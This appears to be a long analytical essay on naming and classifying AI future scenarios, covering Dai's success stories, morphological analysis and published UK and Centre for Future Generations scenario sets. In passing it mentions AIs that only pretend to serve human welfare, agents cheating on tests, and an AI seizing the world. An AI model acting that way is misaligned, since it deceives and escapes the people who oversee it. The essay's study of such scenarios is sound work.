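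The guardrail shows why the setting matters. If it allows only actions with at most a probability p of causing harm, and agents take N actions, the expected number of harmful actions is at most

N × p

With a limit of one in a million, agents that take 1,000 actions a day would take at most one harmful action every 1,000 days on average. Agents that take a million actions a day could take one every day. These figures assume that the probabilities are accurate and that every developer includes the guardrail, because the limit would not apply to an agent without it.

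In July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, announced a mathematical framework for a system that predicts honestly without pursuing goals. Even a complete proof of honesty would not settle who uses the system or whether other developers install it. Bengio told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has a prominent board.

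In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two scenarios for the years up to 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, powerful, controllable systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The "d/acc" pathway (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) spreads power widely and prioritises technologies that protect people.

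"Tool AI" describes what people build, and "d/acc" describes who builds it and which technologies come first. A world where thousands of groups develop defensive tools would fit both names. Some arguments about combining the pathways would also fit both in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview with one of the two authors. Readers who see the two names side by side could easily think they have to choose between them.

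The institute says each scenario is "plausible given specific conditions", and it maps those conditions along with timelines and tensions. The most demanding condition comes from an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI pathway. *Keep The Future Human* argues that developers must not build any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. If a single country allows such systems, one developer may build an AGI while the rest of the world has only tools.

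The essay also uses "tool" differently from Karnofsky. Aguirre means AI that people can control, including systems with a good deal of autonomy if they are narrow or weak. His examples of the least problematic systems include AlphaGo, which Gwern cites to show that agents do better than tools, and a bot that bids in auctions, which is an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it acts on its own calculations. So a scenario called "Tool AI" needs a definition even before the world conditions are added.

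| Proposal | Condition it needs | What its supporters say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Broad services come before equally capable agents | Drexler states it |
| Comprehensive AI Services | People prepare defences in time | Drexler states it |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Misuse of the services stays limited | Drexler lists misuse as a risk |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Developers of agents install it | The paper's abstract appeals to developers and policymakers, but describes no enforcement |
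| Scientist AI in any use | The people in control don't use it to dominate others | Bengio states it |
| Tool AI pathway | Nobody builds AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable | Aguirre states it |

The papers state the conditions, but the scenario names omit them. The name "Scientist AI" describes only the system's design. That may be enough for a colleague building the system, but a minister deciding whether to require it also needs to know the conditions.

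### Combining autonomy with required advantage

Dai's table can be used to measure how much the system type contributes. Autonomy, the row closest to the system type, separates the Sovereign Singleton and the Corrigible Contender from each other and from the other three stories, which are all rated "Low". The required capability advantage also gives three groups, as the sorting by leading actors showed, but it pairs the Sovereign Singleton with the Pivotal Tool and the Contender with the Improver. Together, the two rows separate all five stories.

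| | High advantage required | Low advantage required | No advantage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Sovereign Singleton | | |
| Medium autonomy | | | Corrigible Contender |
| Low autonomy | Pivotal Tool | Research Assistant | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver |

Other pairs of rows can do the same. Of the 21 possible pairs in the table, six separate all five stories:

- autonomy and required advantage
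- difficulty of the safety work and required advantage
- difficulty of the safety work and tolerance of a capability trade-off
- difficulty of the safety work and global coordination
- reliance on human safety and required advantage
- reliance on human safety and tolerance of a capability trade-off

Each pair combines a row about the AI or its users with a row about the competitive or political setting. A classification of these stories needs at least one row of each kind, because the Improver and the Research Assistant match on every row about the AI or its users, and the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool match on every row about the setting.

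The pairs that use human safety depend on disputed entries. If Krueger was right that the Pivotal Tool relies little on human safety, that story would match the Sovereign Singleton in both pairs. The pairs that use difficulty depend on estimates that Dai called subjective. Autonomy and required advantage are the safest pair to use because nobody in the discussion disputed their entries, though those entries are still one person's judgement about five stories.

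This is a reason to use names that combine a system type with one world condition. For example, "task AI with a decisive lead" distinguishes the Pivotal Tool scenario from one in which people use a task AI under a treaty. If the name were only "tool AI" or "decisive lead", the reader would have to guess the missing condition or system type.

### When the type should lead, follow or go

Whether a scenario's name includes the system type, and where, should depend on the decision the name is for. The person choosing the name can imagine the same scenario with a different system type and check whether the decision would change. If it wouldn't, the name can omit the type. If it would, the type should stay. It should come first if the people deciding can choose the type or fund research on it, and otherwise after the condition they can influence.

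| Decision | Effect of changing the type | Place of the type |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory decides whether its next system may act or only answer | It changes the decision, and the laboratory chooses the type | First |
| A funder compares research on safe oracles with research on specifying values | It changes which research is useful, and the funder can pay for either | First |
| Two governments negotiate a ten-year limit on AI | It changes what inspectors must look for, but companies choose what to build within the limit | After the agreement |
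| A health ministry regulates companies that make DNA to order | The checks are much the same whatever AI designed the sequence | Omitted |

The rule also gives a practical answer to Gwern. A company that would lose its customers within months if it sold only tools can't really choose the system type, so the name of a scenario for its board should start with the competition and mention the type second. If a treaty later bans autonomous agents everywhere, the company would no longer lose its customers by selling only tools, but it still couldn't choose the type, so the name should start with the treaty.

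## Combining the variables and removing impossible cases

Autonomy and required advantage distinguish Dai's five stories. A table with three values for each variable has nine cells, so four are empty. Two of these are the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton. The other two may be impossible, or they may be stories that nobody has written yet. One way to find out is morphological analysis, which involves listing every combination of several variables and then removing the inconsistent ones.

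### The method, step by step

In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) describes the method as breaking a complicated concept into simple variables and then recombining them in every possible way. The first four steps below are his. Scenario writers add the fifth because too many combinations usually remain.

1. Choose the variables that matter most to the problem.
2. Define the values that each variable can take.
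3. List the combinations, taking one value from each variable.
4. Compare the values two at a time, and remove every combination that contains a pair that can't coexist.
5. Group the remaining combinations into a manageable number of scenarios.

Comparing pairs saves a great deal of work. With k variables of v values each, the numbers are

combinations = vᵏ

pairs to check = v² × k × (k − 1) / 2

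Seven variables with six values each give 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs of values. Ritchey reports that ruling out impossible pairs can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations. Removing 99% would still leave about 2,800 in this example.

If each variable has v values, ruling out one pair of values from two variables removes 1/v² of the combinations. With two values per variable, that is a quarter of the list, so one wrong judgement can remove many scenarios that should have stayed.

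Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair. It may be a contradiction in terms, such as a world with a single developer and a race between two. It may be very unlikely in practice, such as a worldwide halt to AI training in a year of record chip sales. Or the analysts may exclude it because of their own values or purposes. Ritchey calls this last kind of constraint normative and says analysts should use it with care and label it clearly. He also advises keeping an open mind about combinations that look strange at first, since some turn out to be new ideas.

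Checking values only in pairs can miss a contradiction among three of them. For example, any two of the statements "Company A is ahead of B", "B is ahead of C" and "C is ahead of A" can be true together, but all three can't.

### Sixteen cases

In a small example, each of the four world conditions has two values. Takeoff is fast (weeks or less) or slow (at least a few years). Either one actor or several are near the frontier. Access is wide or narrow. Coordination is strong if the major powers keep to an agreement that limits AI, and weak otherwise. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases.

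To place the five stories among them, we need a value for each condition. The access and coordination columns below come from Dai's table, where "weak" means that the story doesn't assume strong coordination. We inferred the other two columns from his descriptions. A question mark shows a guess that could reasonably be different.

| Story | Takeoff | Actors | Access | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
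| Sovereign Singleton | Either | One | Narrow | Weak |
| Pivotal Tool | Either | One | Narrow | Weak |
| Research Assistant | Slow | Several (?) | Narrow | Weak |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Slow | Several (?) | Narrow (?) | Strong |
| Corrigible Contender | Slow | Several | Wide | Weak |

The Research Assistant project has a small lead, so its rivals are probably still near the frontier, but someone who counts only the leader would count one actor. The Improver works with any number of developers, and in Shah's version the public may well have access. With these guesses, the stories fall into five of the 16 cases.

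| | Wide access, strong coordination | Wide access, weak coordination | Narrow access, strong coordination | Narrow access, weak coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, one actor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4: Sovereign Singleton, Pivotal Tool |
| Fast takeoff, several actors | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Slow takeoff, one actor | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12: Sovereign Singleton, Pivotal Tool |
| Slow takeoff, several actors | 13 | 14: Corrigible Contender | 15: Improver (?) | 16: Research Assistant (?) |

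Eleven cases are empty, and it is tempting to remove many of them with a few simple rules. Three such rules sound reasonable.

| Rule | Cases removed | What the rule overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| One actor makes coordination pointless | 1, 3, 9, 11 | A joint international project |
| A fast takeoff leaves only one actor | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Rivals that start within days of each other |
| A fast takeoff leaves no time for an agreement | 1, 3, 5, 7 | An agreement made before takeoff begins |

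The rule about one actor fails because governments can coordinate by merging their projects. If the United States, China and other countries closed their national programmes and built one laboratory together, there would be only one actor at the frontier, but an agreement would have created it and would keep members from restarting their own projects. The Centre for Future Generations' definitions allow for this, since its "clear front-runner" can be a multilateral consortium and its treaty can permit advanced development only at designated international companies.

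The mistake comes from assuming that only rival developers coordinate. If coordination includes agreements among states about who may develop AI, the rule no longer holds, and cases 1, 3, 9 and 11 return to the list.

A fast takeoff will probably leave a single actor, but two rivals could start almost together, for example if one has just stolen the other's model. Removing every case that combines a fast takeoff with several actors would therefore exclude what may be the most dangerous race. The rule that a fast takeoff prevents coordination because it leaves no time to negotiate fails if countries have already built something like the MIRI team's Off Switch. It would be correct if "coordination" meant only agreements negotiated during takeoff.

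Applying all three rules would cut the list from 16 cases to eight but keep all five stories. An analyst who tested the rules only against known stories would find nothing wrong, even though the rules had removed the joint project, the agreement made in advance and the close race.

Rejecting the three rules leaves all 16 cases, but comparing the pairs is still useful because it exposes vague definitions. Ritchey calls this "garbage detection". For example, "one actor" and "wide access" are compatible if one company serves a billion users, but not for long if access comes through open weights. Whether cases 1, 2, 9 and 10 can last depends on which meaning of "wide access" the analyst chose.

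The empty cases can also suggest stories. *AI 2040: Plan A* belongs in case 13 because it has a slowed takeoff, several companies, wide access and an agreement between the major powers. Case 11 could hold a version of the Corrigible Singleton in which an international laboratory runs one AI that accepts correction from the laboratory's member states. The grid shows only that the four conditions don't rule these stories out, not whether they would end well.

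Once the list is complete, an analyst can also fix one or two variables and see what remains. Ritchey does this with a model for reorganising a Swedish defence research agency. In that model, choosing a type of organisation and a leadership culture shows which values of the other five variables are compatible with them. In the grid above, anyone who expects a fast takeoff can ignore the bottom two rows, which leaves only two of the five stories, the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool.

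These two stories always appear together because they require the same setting. Separating them would require a fifth variable that describes the AI, such as whether it waits for instructions, and this would double the number of cases from 16 to 32. The grid also has no place for a six-month takeoff. Adding only a third value for takeoff would raise the number from 16 to 24.

### From 32 combinations to five British scenarios

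The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes an exercise that the office carried out quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. The office consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each of the five, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to reach a manageable set of scenarios.

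Five variables with two values each give 32 combinations. The office compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the ones they found diverse and interesting enough. The office wrote up the five winners as full narratives, restoring the detail that the two-valued outcomes had left out.

Clustering removed nearly all the possible combinations before anyone compared a pair. If each of the 27 original uncertainties had two values, there would be about 134 million combinations. Clustering does no harm if the uncertainties in a cluster rise and fall together, but some may not. For example, the "higher use" outcome combines heavy use of AI with positive public sentiment and with businesses and governments that ask for the public's views. The scale therefore has no place for heavy use that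 the public resents, yet one of the finished scenarios, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, comes close to that, with AI in use across many business sectors and a strong public backlash.

The office rejected 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Another eight passed that check, but the experts didn't vote them into the final five. The methods chapter doesn't list either group, so readers can't tell whether a missing combination was rejected as implausible or the experts just found others more interesting.

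This matters when readers look for patterns in the scores, which run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario (2023) | Access | Safety | Cooperation | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

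Both scenarios with open access have low safety, and all three with controlled access have high safety. None scores above 3 for cooperation. These patterns may reflect the purpose of the exercise as much as any real link between openness and danger or any real unwillingness of countries to cooperate. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. It wanted to give ministers difficult futures in which to test policies, and most of its experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios exclude.

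For the same reason, the 2023 set is a poor source of success scenarios. The office described a positive future separately and suggested that governments work backwards from the future they want. This is closer to what Dai asked safety researchers to do.

The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The office separated job losses from adoption, so a scenario can have widespread AI without widespread unemployment. It also added the scenario *Augmented Growth*, with top scores for security and cooperation, to balance risks with opportunities.

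The update leaves one gap from 2023, because the only scenario that scores above 3 for distribution, *Open Frontier*, scores 2 for security. The update also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and the three scenarios with the most capable systems all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The office acknowledges that law, cost or culture could keep people from using very capable AI, but none of these three scenarios covers that case. A health ministry that wants to prepare for very capable systems that hospitals may not use would need to write its own scenario.

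### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations used the same method with more variables. It says that it began with 25, although its published tables contain only 22. It looked for causally independent variables that could change major decisions. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on what AI can do, and a public backlash because it matters mainly through its effect on investment and treaties. Nine yes/no variables remained:

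- AI agents can do well-defined tasks from ordinary jobs.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse of closed models and of tools for designing biological material.
- Researchers know a method of alignment that works beyond human ability.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
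- The weights of a very large model are public.
- The American and Chinese governments are both running big projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI.

Nine such variables give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre then looked for pairs and triplets that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Its method page describes four such exclusions, and the effect of these four is easy to calculate. An exclusion that involves open weights and guardrails leaves three quarters of the list, and one that involves a front-runner, a narrow American lead and the absence of a treaty leaves seven eighths. The other two both involve automated research and together leave five eighths:

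512 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 5/8 = 210

If these were the only exclusions, 210 combinations were left, and the Centre still had to group them into about ten. Grouping therefore narrowed the set more than removing bad combinations did, and it depended more on judgement. The Centre started with clusters it considered "must-have", such as an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. It then asked whether changing another variable, such as open weights or alignment, would change the story much, and gave the variation its own scenario only if it would.

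Expert feedback changed the set again. In the first draft, the arms race scenario led to acute conflict. Reviewers argued that countries might act with more restraint, so the Centre wrote both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the final set of five scenarios, each with two endings. The last column below summarises their narratives.

| Scenario | Endings | Main difference between the endings |
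|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether open AI agents become good enough for mass hacking |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | Whether the dominant companies use their power against governments |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Whether alignment research succeeds and more countries join the agreement |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
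| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | Whether the AIs broadly serve human welfare or only pretend to |

In *Big AI* and *Arms Race*, the main difference between the endings isn't one of the nine variables. It came from writing the stories and discussing them with experts. This isn't a fault, but it means that the list of 512 combinations was a starting point and doesn't guarantee that the final set covers everything important.

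Özcan and colleagues plot the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, and describe the positions as approximate. Two axes are much easier to understand than nine, but neither axis shows whether governments cooperate, which is what *Diplomacy* is about.

A list of yes/no values also can't record the order of events. In *Licensed Utopia*, for example, the best systems are at first scarce and extremely expensive, and treaty countries later raise the limit so that the public can benefit from them. In the 16-case grid, this story would move from case 15 to case 13.

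### Four exclusions in the Centre's method

The four exclusions on the Centre's method page show how easily even careful people who publish their reasons can make mistakes when removing impossible cases.

| Combination excluded, as printed | The Centre's reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, but guardrails against misuse fail | Open models without misuse are less relevant to policy | The printed pair is the opposite of the one described |
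| Clear front-runner and narrow American lead, without a treaty | Both can't be true at once | The page defines the narrow lead in two opposite ways |
| No automated research and no reliable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI can't do its own research | The variable is unimportant here, but the combination is possible |
| US–China race without automated research | Governments wouldn't make AI a security priority | Governments may act on expectations |

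#### Open weights without misuse

The Centre left out the scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. In Ritchey's terms, this is a normative constraint, and the Centre labels it as he recommends. The choice is defensible for a government preparing for disasters, but it leaves out a possible success, which matters to someone looking for success scenarios.

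The Centre gives this exclusion as "open weights = 1, guardrails = 0", where 0 means that the guardrails are not good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. Taken literally, the exclusion would remove the worlds with misuse and keep the ones without it. The final set follows the written explanation instead. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, for example, users break an open model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

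Changing the 0 to a 1 wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the Centre's guardrail variable covers closed models and biological design tools. A closed model can have excellent guardrails while criminals misuse an open one. To exclude combinations that have open models but no misuse of them, the Centre would need a variable for that misuse.

The exclusion matters most for the Corrigible Contender, in which many people have powerful AI and the world still does well. In the final set, *A Bright Winter* comes closest to an open success. Cheap AI is widely available and the worst dangers never appear, but AI progress has levelled off, and the companies that share models publish older or smaller ones. *The Cognitive Revolution* has much more powerful open models and ends mostly well, but first terrorists use one of these models to make a virus and release it at an airport, and only a swift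 lockdown prevents an outbreak.

Neither story shows people using powerful open models safely throughout, nor do the two British sets, although the Centre calls this outcome plausible. A minister who read all three sets might assume that experts had considered it and found it impossible.

#### The American lead

The Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in its table of variables, but as at least one year in its explanation of the exclusion. The exclusion makes sense only under the first definition.

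Suppose an American company is 18 months ahead of everyone else and there is no treaty. Under the table's definition, the company is a clear front-runner and the American lead isn't narrow, so this world stays on the list. Under the later definition, both variables are true, so the exclusion would remove the most obvious setting for a Sovereign Singleton or a Pivotal Tool built in the United States. The later definition is therefore almost certainly a slip.

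Even the table's definition of a narrow lead needs a lower limit. If a Chinese company were 18 months ahead, the leading American developer would still literally be "less than 1 year ahead", so the exclusion would remove every world with a Chinese front-runner and no treaty. Defining a narrow lead as between zero and 12 months avoids this. A narrow lead would then conflict with a clear front-runner unless the front-runner came from a third country, which is unlikely but logically possible.

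#### Worlds that should merge

The exclusion about alignment removes a combination that is possible, on the grounds that one of its variables is unimportant. The Centre reasons that misalignment is less dangerous if AI never automates research, so it matters less whether a reliable alignment method exists. That is a good reason to merge "method" and "no method" into one case when research isn't automated. Deleting the "no method" case would leave only worlds in which AI progress is slow but researchers have still solved alignment for systems beyond human ability.

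*A Bright Winter* seems to belong to the case the exclusion would remove. Its AI agents are poor at long research tasks, and their developers still struggle to stop them from cheating on tests. The story is in the final set, so the Centre presumably merged the two cases in practice.

#### Races that start early

The Centre also excludes a state-backed race between the United States and China without automated research, arguing that only the rapid gains from automation would make AI a national security priority. This is an empirical judgement, and the Centre's own *Arms Race* scenario gives a reason to doubt it. In that scenario, the American president launches a secret project in late 2026 after an AI finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. AI agents don't dramatically accelerate research until about a year later. If a breakthrough in hacking can start the race, the race could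 also continue even if automated research never arrives.

None of these problems is visible in the totals. The Centre would be left with 210 combinations whether it excluded open weights with good guardrails or with bad ones, and whether it merged the two alignment cases or deleted one. The simplest way to find such errors is to turn an excluded combination into a sentence and read it. For example, "Anyone can download a powerful model, and criminals misuse it on a large scale" obviously describes a world that the Centre wanted to keep.

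### What an extra variable costs

The Centre chose morphological analysis because, unlike a two-axis chart, it can handle more than two variables. Each added variable makes a scheme more precise but multiplies the number of combinations.

| Scheme | Variables | Values each | Combinations | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World conditions | 4 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
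| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026, if fully listed | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |
| The Centre's original variables, if all yes/no | 25 | 2 | About 34 million | 1,200 |

A computer can easily list 34 million combinations, but people have to judge the pairs. If a team judges 98% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 62% chance of getting all 24 pairs right in the smallest scheme, but only about a 5% chance of getting all 144 right in the Centre's. The true error rate is unknown, and many mistakes would do little harm, but a larger scheme gives a team many more chances to delete a quarter of its list by accident.

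Using more variables also doesn't give readers more scenarios. One organisation started with 32 combinations and the other with 512, but both published five main scenarios. If 210 combinations did go into the Centre's ten endings, each ending represents 21 of them on average. A reader who knows only an ending's title can't tell which variables its story depends on.

A variable is worth the combinations it adds if it separates a story that ends well from one that ends badly, or if it would change what somebody should do. Whether an AI waits for instructions is worth including because the Pivotal Tool depends on careful users after launch and the Sovereign Singleton doesn't. The Centre considered adding a variable for whether at least half of Americans believe that AI systems are conscious, which would have doubled the list to 1,024 combinations. It left this out because it expected the belief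 to matter mainly by changing the chance and details of a treaty, which the list already covered.

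## Choosing a name and testing it on readers

After reducing many variables to a handful of scenarios, an author has to name each one, usually in two to four words. Many people will come across only the name, in a meeting or a headline, and guess the rest of the scenario. A good name helps them guess correctly, or at least realize that something is missing.

### Naming styles in use

Authors have named AI scenarios after the system and its position among rivals, a single condition, a policy, a rank or a date.

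| Style | Example | What a reader can infer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| System type and polarity | Sovereign Singleton | An AI acts on its own and has no effective rival | Takeoff must have been fast |
| One condition | Take-Off | AI progress became very rapid | Every scenario with this name ends the same way |
| One condition | Open Frontier | Powerful models are openly available | AI is advancing quickly |
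| Policy | Off Switch and Halt | Somebody can stop AI, and does | The switch is a button on one machine |
| Rank | Plan A | It is somebody's first choice | It is the most likely plan |
| Date | AI 2040 | Something important happens by 2040 | It is a forecast |

"Sovereign Singleton" conveys a lot in two words, but only to people who know Bostrom's vocabulary. Others may take "sovereign" to mean a monarch or a state. The name also doesn't show that the outcome is good, since it would equally fit an AI that seized the world for goals nobody wanted. Dai's alternative name, "Friendly AI", suggests a good outcome but not that one AI is in charge of everything.

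Names based on one condition are easy to remember, but different authors can use the same name for different stories. The British *Take-Off* is about dangerous AIs, while the Centre for Future Generations' *Take-off* has one bad ending and one that is mostly good. "Open Frontier" sounds like a rush into new territory, but AI progress slows in that scenario.

A policy name suits officials because it describes something they could do, but it doesn't indicate whether the policy works. "Off switch" also naturally describes a way to shut down a single AI system, whereas the MIRI team means governments' ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere.

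"Plan A" can't mislead anyone about takeoff or access because it describes neither. But letters make sense only within one list. Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a small team inside a company, while the AI Futures Project uses "Plan D" for a race. In everyday English, "plan A" can also mean what people expect to do, and one author of the Plan A scenario thinks it probably won't happen.

Dates are ambiguous too. The date in *AI 2040* is when superintelligence arrives after a deliberate delay, while the date in *AI Scenarios 2030* is the year the scenarios describe. A date is useful in a forecast because people can later check it, but a recommended plan that started three years late would need a new title.

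Some names, such as *Licensed Utopia*, *Decentralised Mayhem* and *AI "Wild West"*, also include a verdict on the outcome. This is convenient in a summary because readers learn the author's view at once, but it makes the names less suitable for a debate about whether the outcome is good. Someone who thinks a licensing system would be oppressive would first have to dispute the word "utopia".

### The naming exchange under Dai's post

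Dai had asked for better names, and one commenter suggested some in case he wanted them all to alliterate. The Pivotal Tool would become the "Pivotal Performer" if the AI was a tool, or the "Pivotal Predictor" if it was an oracle. The Research Assistant would become the "Rapid Researcher".

Dai replied that he hadn't been trying to alliterate, except perhaps subconsciously. He mostly meant clearer names when he asked for better ones, and he would give up a lot of alliteration or any other literary device for clarity. He later added that he would also give some weight to the terms people already use.

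The suggestions would have improved one name by using separate words for a task AI and an oracle, which is a useful distinction and avoids the misleading word "tool". The other suggested name, "Rapid Researcher", is worse than the original because "Rapid" could wrongly suggest a fast takeoff, and dropping "Assistant" hides that people direct the research.

An established name can be unclear to new readers. "Singleton" has a precise meaning for people who have read Bostrom, and replacing it would make it harder for them to connect the scenario to a large literature, but everyone else has to look it up. Another reader asked Dai to spell out "CAIS" (Comprehensive AI Services) because a newcomer wouldn't understand the abbreviation. The same reader expected to return to the post during future AI discussions to work out which scenario each person had in mind. An author who expects readers to use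 a post this way should keep an established term only if a definition appears next to it.

The definition needs as much care as the name. One commenter wanted Dai to specify whether a Corrigible Contender follows what its users currently want or what they would want on reflection. The commenter thought this was worth fixing because people would probably keep referring to the post.

### Experiments on different words for the same system

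Psychologists have studied whether the name of a technology changes how people judge it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". With no other information about the system, they rated six of its properties from 1 to 5.

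| Property | Share of the variation in ratings that the terms explained |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Resemblance to a human | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than an "automated system" and less controllable than a "computer program". They were also more likely to attribute human characteristics to it than to most of the other terms.

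The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story, adapted from an earlier study by Lee, in which a system either assigned an employee called Chris to maintenance work in a factory or evaluated his calls with customers. Each version gave the system one of six names or replaced it with a human manager, which made 14 groups of about 44 people each.

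Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". They also rated the algorithm and the statistical model as fairer. But the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings of the six terms for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work. The term had no significant effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

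Lee found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager for assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They conclude that their choice of term could have decided whether they confirmed Lee's finding. This is probably true, but terminology can't fully explain the different results, because Lee's own word, "algorithm", was one of those four. Because the groups were small, a term that gave a significant result may also differ only slightly in its effect on trust from one that didn't.

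None of the participants judged an AI scenario, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about scenario names. They suggest that names most influence people who know nothing else about what is being named. Someone who hears only "Research Assistant" may imagine a more controllable system than someone who hears "Pivotal Tool", even though Dai rates both as low in autonomy. The task results are somewhat reassuring because a different word didn't change every judgement. A scenario's name will therefore probably affect first impressions, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much, or whether the effect lasts once readers have a full description.

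### How a list of scenarios affects probability judgements

Names usually come in lists, and dividing an outcome into named parts can change how likely it seems. In one experiment, people estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others put cancer at 18%, heart attack at 22% and other natural causes at 33%, which adds up to 73% for the same category.

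Tversky and Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with its alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. "Unpacking" H, by listing the ways it could happen, can bring more evidence to mind and raise s(H). Unpacking A has the opposite effect on the probability of H.

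Suppose someone's support is 4 for "AI turns out well" and 6 for "AI turns out badly", so they judge a good outcome 40% likely. If a list of five named success stories raises their support for success to 6, that probability rises to 50%, although they have learned nothing about how likely any of the stories is. A list of five named disasters would lower the estimate. One reader of Dai's post reported feeling surprisingly calm with the usual success stories laid out, which may be a good reason to read the list but isn't evidence about the odds.

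Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from this effect. In another experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches estimated where a missing person was. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside the area.

Later research found that examples can also lower people's probability estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students descriptions such as one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". For others, the question included an animal she might easily hate, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or one she was less likely to hate,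 "horses or some other types of pets".

| Wording of the question | Mean judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example | 57.3% |
| Atypical example | 44.6% |

The typical examples made almost no difference, and the atypical ones lowered the estimate by more than 11 points. When students memorised the examples beforehand and then answered the question without them, the estimates stayed at about 55%, so the examples had an effect only when they were part of the question. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. They attribute this to people thinking mainly about the examples they read instead of those they would have thought of themselves.

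The variety of the examples also matters. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. People who read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" tended to give higher estimates than those who read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, varied examples led to higher estimates overall.

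Based on these findings, readers of success stories would probably give lower estimates for "a good outcome, for example because a project uploads fifty safety researchers, or for some other reason" than for "a good outcome". They would probably give higher estimates for a list containing a treaty, a careful company and many competing AIs than for a list of three treaties. A writer could therefore influence readers in either direction without making a false statement.

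The number of headings can have a similar effect, because people who know little about a question tend to divide the probability evenly among the options they are shown. The Government Office for Science's 2026 set has three trajectories and five scenarios, and a takeoff is one of the options in each list. An uninformed reader might put the chance of a takeoff at 33% after seeing the trajectories and at 20% after seeing the scenarios. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated the experiments behind this idea. Most of the original results held up, but the effects were generally weaker.

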